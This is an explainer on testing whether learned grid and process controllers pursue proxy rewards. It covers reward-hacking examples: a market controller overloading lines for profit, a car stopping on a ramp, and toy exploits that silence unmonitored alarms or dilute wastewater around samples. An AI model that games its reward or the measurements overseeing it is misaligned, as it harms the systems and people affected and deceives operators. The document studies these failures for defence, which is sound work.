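# Exploit-relocation tests: does a grid or process controller seek a proxy goal by new routes?

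## What is an exploit-relocation test?

An exploit-relocation test is an experiment on a controller, a trained program that sets switches, valves, setpoints or generator output in a power grid or process plant. The controller has learned in a simulator to get a high score with a trick that fails to do the job its designers intended. Engineers close the loophole that the trick depends on, leave at least one other open, and run the controller again. If it reaches the same score by another trick, that is some evidence that the score itself steers its behaviour. If it keeps making the old moves after they stop raising the score, it has more likely learned a habit.

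### What grid and process controllers do

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from generators to the regions that use it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that grid operators must always respect: every line stays below its thermal limit, voltage stays within a safe range, and generation matches consumption. Power spreads over the lines according to physical laws, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts to other lines and may overload them too.

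*Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018), which describes an early grid simulator, explains why the thermal limit matters. A line that carries too much current heats up and stretches, and the air beneath it may no longer protect people on the ground from an electric arc. Replacing a melted high-voltage line takes several weeks and can cost millions of euros, so the system automatically disconnects an overloaded line. Operators try to prevent such disconnections by switching lines on or off, changing how much each generator produces, or regrouping the connections inside a substation so that the current divides differently.

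Process plants pose the same sort of problem with other quantities. An operator picks a setpoint, the value at which some temperature, level or concentration should stay, and the controller adjusts valves, pumps or coolant to hold it there. A standard example is the stirred-tank reactor, in which substance A turns into substance B while cooling water runs through a coil. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the controller must hold the concentration of A at its setpoint by adjusting only the temperature of the cooling water. The reaction rate depends on the reactor's temperature, and the reaction itself changes that temperature, so the controller cannot change temperature and concentration independently.

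### How a simulator trains a controller

The controllers at issue here learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error under a numerical score. At each time step the controller receives an observation, such as the flow on every line or the temperature in the tank. It picks an action. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a reward, a single number. The controller's policy is the rule that links observations to actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the weights of that network so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over a whole run:

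E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum reflects the designers' purpose only through the rewards they wrote down, so anything they left out affects training only if it happens to correlate with something they included.

An untrained controller can't safely learn by trial and error on a live grid, and records of human operators are a poor substitute. Lerousseau notes that the French grid's logs show what operators did but don't reliably show why. A physical simulator can generate as much experience as training needs.

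Two simulators serve as examples throughout. Grid2Op is an open-source Python package that RTE, the French transmission operator, built for a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. According to van der Sar and colleagues, a run proceeds in five-minute steps, the controller can switch lines, regroup substation connections, adjust generation or use storage, and the run ends early if the grid splits apart or any customer or generator is disconnected. In the contests, the simulator itself controls voltage and balances supply and demand, so a controller trained there learns mainly to manage line loading.

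PC-Gym, also open-source, simulates chemical processes, including the stirred-tank reactor and a set of four linked water tanks whose levels depend on two pumps. Users can write their own reward functions and add disturbances and safety limits, so they can easily create a known gap between what a controller's score measures and what its designers want.

### Proxy, exploit, route, patch and relocation

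The intended objective is what the designers want, such as no overloaded lines or less pollutant in the discharge. The proxy is the measured quantity used to score the controller instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their makers, gives two common reasons for using a proxy. The real goal may occur too rarely to guide learning, or it may be too hard to state precisely. The problem with relying on a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

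Bloor and colleagues describe a mild case in the stirred-tank reactor. They set a safe temperature band of 321 to 327 kelvin and trained one controller on a reward that measured only how closely the concentration followed its setpoint. This controller left the band with an estimated probability of 0.0727, mostly by overshooting when the setpoint changed. A second controller, whose reward also penalized leaving the band, left it with an estimated probability of 0.0003. The training method worked in both cases, but the first controller's reward did not take the temperature band into account.

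An exploit is a behaviour that raises the proxy while failing the intended objective. A reward that only partly specifies the goal reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out about programs that learn to write software. An exploit therefore does not imply that the controller understands that it has done anything wrong.

Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose designers want everything put away where it belongs, but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot might then hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. In this example, tidiness is the intended objective, visible clutter is the proxy, and hiding things is the exploit. A route is a distinct sequence of actions and physical effects that leads to the proxy outcome, so hiding things in cabinets is one route and hiding them under tables is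 another.

Suppose the owner locks the cabinets. This is a patch, a change to the environment that stops one exploit from working and leaves at least one other open. If the robot then starts pushing its clutter under the tables, it has relocated, meaning it has reached the same proxy outcome by a different exploit.

How different a route must be to count as new depends partly on judgement. Using the left-hand cabinet when the right-hand one is full hardly qualifies. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which language models searched simulated bodies of rules for loopholes while the experimenters kept adding patches. Later outputs often kept the same underlying mechanism and only looked more compliant with the patch's wording. Under the definition above, such outputs use the old route, which the patch never really closed. For a grid or a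 plant, the physical effects give a firmer test. Two exploits that move the same flow through the same equipment are one route, even if their commands differ slightly.

### The test in four steps

1. Engineers confirm the exploit. They need a measurement of the intended objective that plays no part in the controller's score, and they check over many runs that the proxy goes up while this other measurement gets worse or stays bad. A fixed threshold helps. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, who trained language models to write code, counted an answer as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the incomplete tests that set the reward and below 0.1 on a complete set that training did not use.

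2. They patch it. The patch alters the simulated grid or plant and leaves the scoring formula as it was. The penalty that Bloor and colleagues added to their reactor would not do for this purpose, because it rewrites the score, and a controller that then behaves differently may only be following the new one. Dharna and colleagues draw much the same line between faults that call for a revised reward and faults that call for a repaired environment, though they add that the boundary is fuzzy.

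3. They make sure that another route is open. It is not enough that one exists on paper. Someone has to carry it out in the patched simulator, with a scripted sequence of actions if need be, and show that it still raises the proxy and pays better than doing the job properly. Without that check, a controller that fails to relocate may only have had nowhere to go.

4. They run the controller and record what it does: its actions, the proxy and the separate measurement of the intended objective. They also have to decide whether it may learn from the change. In a frozen test the controller's weights stay as they were before the patch, so any new behaviour has to come from what the controller already learned. In a retrained test it goes on learning, and may find the second exploit by fresh trial and error.

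Whether the controller is frozen or retrained affects the meaning of a result a good deal. If a frozen controller relocates at once, it had some way of reaching the second exploit before anyone closed the first. A retrained controller that relocates after a million further steps may not have had one, since it could have learned the second exploit during those steps from the same reward that led it to the first.

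### Three outcomes and how to read them

The controller may relocate its exploit, reaching the proxy outcome by a new route. For example, if the cabinets are locked, the robot may push the clutter under the table, which reduces visible clutter without making the house tidier. The natural first interpretation is proxy pursuit, in which the controller selects behaviour because it leads to the proxy outcome, and so changes its behaviour when the routes to that outcome change. "Pursuit" describes this dependence and does not imply that the machine is aware of a goal.

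The controller may instead repeat the blocked action. For example, the robot keeps carrying socks to a locked cabinet even though its score drops. This suggests a memorised quirk, which is a learned response tied to particular situations or actions that persists when it no longer raises the score. The patch is needed because, while the exploit still works, a controller with a quirk and one that pursues the proxy can behave identically, and even long observation in the original simulator may not distinguish them.

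The controller may instead return to the intended task, so the robot puts the socks in the drawer. Engineers hope for this outcome, but it is perhaps the easiest to misread. It may mean that the controller already had a competent policy and used the exploit only as a shortcut. But a controller that pursues the proxy will also do the intended task if that scores highest on the proxy among the options it can find. The third step therefore requires an open exploit that scores higher. If the controller still does the intended task, it may simply not have found that exploit yet.

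Real results will often be less clear-cut than this. A controller might find a new route to the proxy goal in some runs and repeat the old exploit in others. It might also perform poorly because the patched simulator is unlike anything in its training, in which case engineers learn little about the exploit.

### Why an engineer would want to know

The two main explanations for an exploit require different repairs. If the exploit is a quirk, one patch can be enough. Engineers close the loophole, check that the controller does its job in the situations where the quirk used to appear, and retrain it if necessary. If the controller pursues the proxy, it will respond to each patch by finding another exploit, as long as one is within its reach. Engineers who keep patching will then find their simulator's weaknesses one at a time, and they would do better to work on the score instead.

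*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that models in five simulated rule systems kept finding more loopholes throughout training, even when it was extended from 10 rounds to 100. Exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward itself. A reactor with a single control probably offers fewer loopholes than written rules do, so a plant controller might run out of them sooner, but this is a guess. A large grid may be more like the rule systems, because it has thousands of lines and many ways to regroup each substation.

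The difference also affects how far to trust a controller that has passed its tests after a patch. A clean run in the patched simulator is fairly reassuring if the original exploit was a quirk. But if the controller is pursuing a proxy, it may only mean that the simulator has no other exploit the controller can reach. A real grid or plant may still have one, because it never matches its simulator exactly.

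Engineers have very little direct evidence about which of these to expect. There seems to be no published relocation test on a grid or process controller, and the nearest experiment, by Beigi and colleagues, concerns language models that write code.

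## What exploits have simulated controllers been found using?

A relocation test has to start from a controller that already uses an exploit, and few such controllers have been reported in power grids or process plants. The one strong case comes from a simulated electricity market. The other candidates are flaws that designers spotted in a scoring formula before any controller used them, exploits from neighbouring fields such as traffic control, and at least one behaviour that may not be an exploit.

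The shortage of documented exploits is probably due in part to underreporting. Dharna and colleagues note that stories of learning systems gaming their scores mostly circulate as informal anecdotes, and 16 of the 26 in their collection appeared there for the first time. According to *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), most studies of learned attacks on power grids train a program to reproduce a scenario that electrical engineers already know. Such studies show that a program can automate a known weakness, but tell us little about what it would find on its own. The 2025 and 2026 literature on grid-topology and battery controllers doesn't seem to document any exploits. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since a team that notices one during development will often just fix the reward without reporting it.

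### A controller that created problems and profited from relieving them

The best-documented case is a 2021 experiment that *Learning new attack vectors* cites as an example of market exploitation. The experiment simulated a market for reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that does no net work but raises or lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a grid operator has to buy it close to where the voltage needs correcting. The simulated operator had no equipment of its own for correcting voltage and bought all its reactive power from generators in a rural grid with 97 connection points. Every 15 minutes, an optimisation program chose the cheapest purchases that kept each voltage within 5% of its reference value and each line and transformer below 60% of capacity. If no purchases could meet these limits, the program relaxed them step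 by step until it found a solution.

The controller set the consumption of nine loads in one part of this grid. It also owned nine generators there, but could not change their output or their prices. Its reward at each step was:

r = payments to its generators − penalty for impossible load commands

The penalty reflects how the experimenters modelled the loads. Each load behaved like a small energy store, so the controller could change when it consumed energy but not the total. The controller received only local readings.

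The loads themselves earned nothing, but the controller learned to use them to push the grid towards its limits, which forced the operator's program to buy reactive power. Congested lines kept more distant suppliers from helping, so much of the money went to the controller's own generators.

The experimenters trained 15 controllers from different random starting points and tested each on twelve weeks of data not used in training. As a baseline, they ran the same weeks with the nine loads following their ordinary pattern. The trained controllers raised the generators' profit by about 323% on average and their market share by about 40%. All 15 raised profit far above the baseline, though the amounts varied widely. Line overloads rose from three in the baseline to an average of about 2,216 with the trained controllers, and cases of low voltage rose from zero to an average of about 3,103.

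The experimenters count a behaviour as an "economic attack" only if it raises the participant's expected profit, harms the health of the grid, and recurs regularly, which rules out lucky accidents. The first two criteria match the definition of an exploit used here, with profit as the proxy. The third is worth adopting too, because a relocation test makes little sense for a behaviour that appears only once.

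This case is unusual because two parties set the goals. The market pays for reactive power as a stand-in for help in keeping voltages and lines within limits, so payment is the proxy and a healthy grid is the intended objective. But the people who trained the controller rewarded profit because they wanted it to find a weakness, and it did. The controller therefore exploited the market's rules but hardly surprised its makers, and someone with worse motives could have trained the same one.

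The experimenters conclude from the results on unseen weeks that the controllers did more than remember the best actions. It does seem that the controllers had not just memorised what to do on particular days. But the market's rules were the same in the test weeks as in training, so a fixed habit of raising consumption in response to certain local readings would have carried over just as well. The behaviour could therefore still be what this report calls a memorised quirk.

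There are other reasons for caution. The experimenters tripled every load's consumption so that nine loads could disturb a grid of this size, a change they call quite unrealistic. A different learning algorithm found no profitable strategy on the same task. The experimenters tested no countermeasure, but they suggest that a less heavily loaded network, together with limits that the purchasing program may exceed for a penalty, could remove the weakness. Either change could serve as a patch, though nobody has shown whether another exploit would remain.

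### Flaws that designers caught in the scoring formula

Designers of grid simulators have found several weaknesses just by inspecting their own formulas. Lerousseau began with the obvious way to penalise overloads, which is to count the overloaded lines:

n = Σ ⌊ fᵢ / Lᵢ ⌋

Here fᵢ is the current on line i, Lᵢ is its thermal limit, and the half-brackets round down, so a line adds nothing until it reaches its limit. A grid with every line at 99% of its limit therefore scores as well as a half-empty one. Two situations with the same count get the same score, however different they are otherwise. And when a line runs close to its limit, a little noise is enough to flip it between harmless and overloaded. Lerousseau replaced the count with a sum of squared loadings:

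u = Σ (fᵢ / Lᵢ)²

The reward for line usage is −u. A controller now gains by relieving any line, and gains most by relieving the heavily loaded ones.

Summing the squares fixes those problems but leaves another. The table compares three scores for a grid of two lines: the count, the sum of squares, and the loading of the worst line alone. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues includes a simple search method whose reward is based on the last of these. Lower is better in every column.

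| Loading of the two lines | Overloaded lines | Sum of squares | Highest loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% and 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 90% and 90% | 0 | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| 110% and 110% | 2 | 2.42 | 1.10 |

The sum of squares scores the top row better than the middle row, although the top row has one overloaded line and the middle row has none. The highest loading ranks those two correctly but is the same in the top and bottom rows, although the bottom row has two overloaded lines. Currents in a real network can't be redistributed this freely. Lerousseau's environment also disconnects overloaded lines and ends the run when a customer loses supply, so overloading a line on purpose may never benefit a controller. Lerousseau found the flaws of the count by analysis and reports no controller that exploited either formula.

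Later contest entries combine more quantities in their rewards. Van der Sar and colleagues list one that gives a weight of 200 to overloads, 30 to the cost of losses and of changing generation, 20 to closeness to a reference layout and 3 to spare line capacity. The weights and the scales of the terms determine how much of one quantity the controller may give up for another, and a grid operator might not accept those trade-offs. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with power system operators, standardises the rewards and adds safety constraints based on the operators' expertise, which may narrow the gap between what controllers are rewarded for and what operators want.

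Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) warn in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* that if most steps bring a negative reward, a controller may learn to crash the grid early, because penalties stop when the run ends. Suppose a controller loses one point for each five-minute step and 100 for a crash. Ignoring discounting, it loses 864 points over a full three-day run of 864 steps, but only about 110 if it crashes the grid at the tenth step.

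They avoided this by making the reward mostly positive. An invalid action earns 0, and a valid one normally earns:

R = (maximum loss − actual loss) / maximum loss

The maximum loss is the value of all the power generated, and the actual loss is the value of the part that never reaches customers. The price of electricity cancels out, so R is power delivered divided by power generated. Each further step with the grid running adds to the total reward, so the controller no longer gains by crashing the grid.

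Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues also checked for what they call "reward farming", in which a controller earns a high reward but does badly on important things the reward omits. They scored their controllers separately with the rule from the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which adds the cost of energy losses to a large charge for all demand left unserved after a blackout. A controller that never acts scores 0, and one that cuts the resulting cost by 80% scores 100. Their controllers scored above 100 in many scenarios, including two held out of training, and the team reports no exploit.

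This is a good habit but a fairly weak check. Both measures count energy losses, and the contest score adds a charge for blackouts. The controller that never acts fails to complete 17 of the 20 scenarios, so much of the saving probably comes from avoiding blackouts. Neither measure includes line loading, so a controller could do well on both while running its lines close to their limits for days, as long as it didn't cause a blackout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard advice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, but this helps only if those metrics measure something that the reward does not.

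### What more capable controllers do with a flawed proxy

The systematic evidence that trained controllers exploit flaws like these comes from outside grid control. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulators, covering road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari flying game. They trained controllers on each proxy and measured the intended objective separately. Five of the nine proxies produced controllers that did badly on the intended objective. Researchers still use similar tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests its repair method on traffic, pandemic and glucose control.

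In the clearest traffic example, a self-driving car joins a motorway from a ramp among simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes but use average speed as the proxy. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slows the motorway a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the motorway then keep their speed, which raises the average, but the average commute gets much longer because the stopped car makes no progress.

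*Repairing Reward Functions* includes a toy task with a simpler exploit. A controller moves around a grid and is supposed to water tomatoes. Its score depends on how the tomatoes look, and one square holds a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. A process plant would have much the same weakness if its controller could influence the reading of a badly placed sensor.

Pan and colleagues also studied how exploits depend on the controller's capability. They varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and in some tasks they varied training time, action precision or observation quality. More capable controllers tended to score as well or better on the proxy and worse on the intended objective. For four of the nine proxies, the score on the intended objective fell abruptly because networks above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour,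 as happened on the ramp.

A small controller may show no exploit in a simulator where a larger one would. In a relocation test, it may likewise fail to relocate its exploit because it is too weak to find the other route. Reports of negative results should therefore include the controller's size and how long it had trained.

Engineers also cannot rule out exploits by checking that a proxy is positively correlated with the intended objective. In most of the tasks that Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated even under the trained controller, but exploits still appeared.

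### When is a saving bought with discomfort an exploit?

So far the verdicts have been fairly easy, since nobody wants a car parked on a ramp. Heating and cooling gives a harder case. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, trained controllers to set the heating and cooling temperatures in a simulated two-zone data centre. Their reward was:

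r = −ω λₚ P − (1 − ω) λ꜀ d

P is the power demand, and d is how many degrees the temperature is outside the range 18 to 27 °C. The constants λₚ and λ꜀ put watts and degrees on a common scale, and ω, which is 0.5 in most experiments, divides the weight between power and temperature.

Manjavacas and colleagues compared three learning algorithms with a conventional rule-based controller. One of the three, TD3, earned a better reward than the rule-based controller in all three simulated climates. It used significantly less power than the other controllers but violated the temperature range more. In the hot climate, it kept rooms closer to the upper temperature limit than the rule-based controller did.

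Whether this is an exploit depends on what the designers meant by the weights. Under the formula, one degree outside the range lowers the reward as much as using another (1 − ω)λ꜀ / (ωλₚ) watts. If letting the temperature drift by a degree saves more power than that, the controller gets a higher reward by letting it drift. Manjavacas and colleagues deliberately chose equal weights as the most even-handed option, so the controller made a tradeoff on terms they had set. They add that the result would be less attractive in a building whose temperature must stay in range for safety, and that a designer could give comfort more weight.

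The insulin task shows that outcome figures alone cannot settle whether a controller is exploiting its proxy. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected cost as the intended objective. Their larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk, but the treatment cost more overall, so the result counts as a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions* reverses these roles, with financial cost as the proxy and health risk as the objective. A controller that spent more to make the patient safer would therefore be serving the intended objective in that paper, although the same behavior would count as exploiting the proxy in Pan and colleagues' study.

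*Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a formal definition under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. This definition is useful only once somebody has written down the true reward. A usable criterion for a grid or plant therefore requires the designers to state, before they see the trained controller, which quantities they care about, which limits are absolute, and how much of one quantity they would give up for another. They also choose in advance a reference controller that does the job acceptably, such as the fixed rules in the data centre.

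A behaviour is an exploit if, over repeated runs, it scores better than the reference on the proxy but either breaks an absolute limit more often or leaves the designers worse off by the trade-off rates they stated. If it scores better on the proxy without doing either, it is a permitted trade-off, even if it looks unattractive afterwards.

By this criterion, the data-centre controller's behaviour is not an exploit if the designers want equal weighting, but it is one if 27 °C is an absolute limit for the equipment. The market controller's behaviour is clearly an exploit, because its reward contained no term for grid health while the operator treated voltages and line loadings as hard limits. The criterion can fail, because designers may realise when they see the result that they stated the wrong rates. They should then state new rates and measure again before calling anything an exploit.

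Proxies with wrong weights may be less dangerous than proxies that measure the wrong quantity or only part of the right one. When Pan and colleagues varied network size, one of their four proxies with wrong weights led to bad outcomes, compared with four of the other five. These numbers are small, and one of the wrongly weighted proxies that had seemed harmless became harmful with longer training.

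The distinction matters when testing for relocation. Suppose a patch stops the data-centre controller from saving power by letting one zone run warm, and the controller lets the other zone run warm instead. Any competent controller would make this switch if the stated weights made it worthwhile. If the designers stand by those weights, there is no exploit to relocate, even though the switch looks like relocation.

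### Which cases have a second route?

None of these cases documents a second exploit under the same proxy for a grid or a plant.

In the market experiment, the experimenters found a single exploit, and all 15 controllers used the same general strategy. Low voltage and overloaded lines are more likely parts of one route than two separate routes, because the extra profit tended to disappear when the lines stayed within their limits. Control over the generators' output and bids might open a second route, but the experimenters held both fixed and mention such control as an extension for later work.

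The flaws in the grid rewards are further from being a usable starting point, because no controller has been recorded exploiting them. Pan and colleagues describe several harmful proxies for traffic, but each is a different score, so they are not several routes to one proxy. The data centre has two zones, so a controller could let the temperature drift in either one, but this may be a permitted trade-off.

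The closest example is the flying game, in which Pan and colleagues rewarded the controller for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the intended objective. Larger networks mostly learned to fly well, which raised both the proxy reward and the game's score. Some controllers instead exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. Only one of the two known routes to a high proxy score is an exploit, so if someone fixed the bug and the controller began to fly, it would have returned to the intended task.

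Anyone running a relocation test on a grid or plant will therefore have to build the second route. The market simulation looks like the best place to start because its exploit is already confirmed and measured.

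## How is a test built for a power grid and for a process plant?

A second route is easiest to build in a system small enough to calculate every flow by hand. Design mistakes that would be hard to see in a full-size simulator are also easier to spot there. The grid and treatment plant below are small illustrations with invented numbers.

### A grid with three lines

Three parallel lines, A, B and C, bring power from distant generators to a town that uses 120 MW. A can safely carry 50 MW, B 90 MW and C 30 MW. An alarm monitors A and B but not C, perhaps because C belongs to a neighbouring company that doesn't share its measurements.

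The power on an alternating-current line depends on its phase-angle difference, which is how far the voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. The three lines join the same two points, so they all have the same difference. C also contains a phase shifter, a special transformer that adds to the difference on its own line and so draws more power onto it. *Bilevel Optimization Based Transmission Expansion Planning Considering Phase Shifting Transformer* (2017) gives the flow on such a line as

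P = b(θ + φ)

Here θ is the angle difference between the two ends, φ is the angle the phase shifter adds, and b measures how readily the line carries power. The formula comes from a simplified model, the DC approximation, which Lerousseau explains assumes that lines lose no power, voltages stay near their nominal value, and the angles at the two ends of a line are almost identical.

Suppose A carries power three times as readily as C, and B twice as readily. Let x be the flow that θ alone would cause on C, and let s be the phase shifter's setting, both in megawatts. The flows are then:

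A = 3x, B = 2x, C = x + s

A small generator in the town can supply g megawatts, and the lines bring the rest. The three flows must therefore add up to 120 − g, which gives:

x = (120 − g − s) / 6

With the phase shifter at zero and the local generator off, x is 20 and the flows are 60, 40 and 20 MW. A carries 120% of its rating and the alarm sounds.

The controller can do three things about this. It can open A's breaker, which takes the line out of service, set s anywhere from 0 to 30 MW, or call on the local generator. Its score at each step is:

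r = −10 × (megawatts of overload on monitored lines) − g

The controller loses one point for each megawatt of local generation but none for switching or shifting. Lerousseau notes that switching is also cheap on real grids because operators use their own equipment, whereas changing production is expensive because other companies own the generators.

The designers intend the controller to use 20 MW of local generation, which brings the flows on A, B and C to 50, 33.3 and 16.7 MW and incurs a 20-point penalty. But suppose the controller instead learns in training to open A, which avoids the penalty. B then carries 80 MW and C carries 40 MW. The alarm stops and the score is zero, but C is at 133% of its rating.

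The engineers patch this exploit by locking A's breaker closed, but the phase shifter still allows a second one. At s = 24, the flows become 48, 32 and 40 MW, so the alarm is silent and C is again at 133%. A controller that had only learned to open A would keep sending the blocked command, but one that seeks to keep the alarm silent could use the phase shifter instead.

| Action | A | B | C | Score, A and B monitored | Score, all three monitored |
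|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 | −100 | −100 |
| Open A | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| Shift of 24 MW | 48 | 32 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| 20 MW of local generation | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | −20 | −20 |
| Shift of 13.3 MW and 6.7 MW of local generation | 50 | 33.3 | 30 | −6.7 | −6.7 |

The lower limit of the phase shifter's range matters because, if s could go down to −15, opening A would be part of a good remedy. The controller could open A and then use the phase shifter to push power off C. B would carry 90 MW and C 30 MW, so every line would be within its rating at no cost.

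### Why use of the phase shifter is not itself an exploit

Checking whether the controller used the phase shifter is not a sound way to score the patched runs, because the cheapest legitimate remedy also uses it. That remedy, shown in the last row of the table, combines a shift of 13.3 MW with 6.7 MW of local generation and leaves no line overloaded.

The reason lies in how each line responds to the two actions. *Unified algebraic deviation of distribution factors in linear power flow* (2024) describes factors that separate the effect of a phase shifter from the effect of power entering or leaving the grid. In this grid they follow from the formula for x:

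| Change | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW more shift | −1/2 | −1/3 | +5/6 |
| 1 MW more local generation | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/6 |

The two actions have exactly the same effect on the monitored lines, but only one of them has a cost. A falls to 50 MW when s + g = 20. C then carries 16.7 + s, so it stays within its rating if s is at most 13.3.

A rule based on devices would also miss some exploits. With a shift of 18 MW and 2 MW of local generation, the flows are 50, 33.3 and 34.7 MW. A rule that treated use of the generator as good behaviour would pass this run, although C is at 116% of its rating. The test should therefore score what happens to C, whichever devices the controller used.

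The phase shifter offers a second exploit only when the town's demand is between 113.3 and 130 MW. A is overloaded whenever demand exceeds 100 MW, but up to 113.3 MW the phase shifter alone can relieve A without overloading C, so using it is legitimate as well as free. Above 130 MW, the phase shifter has too little range to silence the alarm by itself. A patched run with demand at 110 MW would therefore provide no evidence about relocation, even if the controller used the phase shifter immediately.

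Monitoring C as well removes the reward for both exploits. Each now leaves a visible overload of 10 MW and scores −100, the same as doing nothing. Without local generation, the best phase-shifter setting is 12 MW, which overloads A by 4 MW and scores −40. The legitimate mix scores −6.7, so it is now the best option. Monitoring C is right in practice, but it can't serve as the patch in a relocation test because it leaves no exploit open.

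### A plant with a discharge limit

A factory sends 100 cubic metres of wastewater an hour into a river. The water contains 15 mg/L of a pollutant, and the permit allows 10 mg/L. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so without treatment 1,500 grams of the pollutant reach the outlet every hour. A treatment unit can remove up to 500 g/h, just enough to bring the discharge down to the limit. A meter takes one sample an hour.

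The controller runs the treatment unit and a valve that adds clean water. Its score for each hour is:

r = −100 × (share of readings above 10 mg/L) − 0.1 × (grams removed) − 0.4 × (cubic metres of clean water added)

The intended remedy is continuous treatment, which carries a penalty of 50 points an hour. In the first exploit, the controller runs the treatment unit for only ten minutes around each sample. The sample measures 10 mg/L and the penalty falls to 8.3 points, but 1,417 of the 1,500 grams still reach the river. The controller can learn this exploit only if it has a clock or some other sign of when the next sample is due.

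Human operators have done much the same thing. Iowa DNR's *Former Sioux City Wastewater Operators Agree To Surrender Certification* describes a sewage plant where chlorine doses rose dramatically on days when staff took E. coli samples and fell again afterward. The state's later lawsuit dates the practice to 2012–2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Sioux City Sued by Iowa Over Wastewater Scheme, River Pollution* (2022). Prosecutors said that cutting the chlorine after the tests saved the city money, according to the Associated Press (2019). The loophole and the incentive are therefore realistic, but the case isn't evidence that a trained controller would find them.

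The patch replaces the hourly sample with continuous measurement. Ten minutes of treatment now leaves the readings above the limit for five-sixths of every hour, and the score drops to −91.7. The second exploit adds 50 cubic metres of clean water an hour. The same 1,500 grams then leave in 150 cubic metres, so the meter reads exactly 10 mg/L and the score is −20.

| Behaviour | Pollutant leaving (g/h) | Score, hourly sample | Score, continuous measurement | Score, continuous limit of 1,000 g/h |
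|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1,500 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Treatment for 10 minutes an hour | 1,417 | −8.3 | −91.7 | −91.7 |
| 50 m³/h of clean water | 1,500 | −20 | −20 | −120 |
| Continuous treatment | 1,000 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The example must also assume that the water valve can change only once an hour. If the valve could open for just ten minutes, the trick that would lose the fewest points in the original plant, 3.3, would be to dilute the water around each sample. After the patch, a controller that had learned this trick would only have to leave the valve open for longer, which would hardly be a new route.

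Regulators respond to dilution in two ways. The US pretreatment rules for industrial discharges to public treatment works, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, forbid diluting a discharge as a substitute for adequate treatment. They also let authorities set limits by mass for plants that do it. *Provisions for Activities Listed in Annex I*, a chapter of the EU's 2010 directive on industrial emissions, applies limits where emissions leave the installation and disregards any dilution before that point.

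The last column of the table corresponds to a limit by mass, under which continuous treatment is the best option. The US rules calculate an equivalent mass limit by multiplying the concentration limit by the plant's actual average flow, which gives 1,000 g/h here. Using the diluted flow of 150 cubic metres per hour would give 1,500 g/h and make the second exploit legal. To prevent this, the rules deny such limits to plants that have used dilution in place of treatment. A test's separate measurement of the intended objective needs the same care, because a measurement that the exploit can also satisfy cannot detect it.

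### Patches to the physics, the permitted actions and the scoring

Engineers can close the same exploit in different places, and the choice affects what a test can show.

| Part changed | Grid | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Replace B with a weaker line rated at 55 MW | Put a large mixing tank after the treatment unit |
| Permitted actions | Lock A's breaker | Let the treatment unit change its setting only once an hour |
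| Scoring | Charge 100 points whenever A is open | Measure continuously |

Changing the physics changes what an action causes. With the weaker line in place, the controller can still open A, but B then carries 80 MW and sets off the alarm. In the plant, a tank holding 200 cubic metres would smooth out short bursts of treatment. Ten minutes of treatment an hour would then leave the discharge between about 14.0 and 14.3 mg/L, so the hourly sample would always fail.

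A change to the permitted actions removes a command or narrows its range. It is usually the easiest patch to make and describe, but it may restrict only one of several commands that have the same effect.

Scoring changes are the least suitable because they give a retrained controller a new proxy to follow and may not affect a frozen one, since the reward matters only during training. If the engineers penalize an open line but don't change the grid or the controller's observations, a frozen controller will keep opening line A regardless of what it learned to pursue.

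Continuous measurement is a borderline case because it changes the number of readings but not the formula, the limit or the measured quantity. It is acceptable in a frozen test if the controller's observations include the latest reading, because the controller then receives a high reading between the old sampling times. The mixing tank is a cleaner choice because it changes neither the meter nor the score.

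PC-Gym makes it fairly easy to change one part at a time. In Bloor and colleagues' code for the stirred-tank reactor, the process model, the cooling temperature range and the reward function are separate entries. Someone building a test could, for example, narrow the original temperature range of 295–302 kelvin without changing the other two.

### Closing the first route completely

Confirming the first exploit in the grid means checking that A would be overloaded without action, that the controller opens A, and that C then exceeds its rating. It also means comparing each run with one in which the controller does nothing, to confirm that opening A caused the overload on C. A controller that opens A at six every evening, regardless of the flows, may produce the same records on a busy day.

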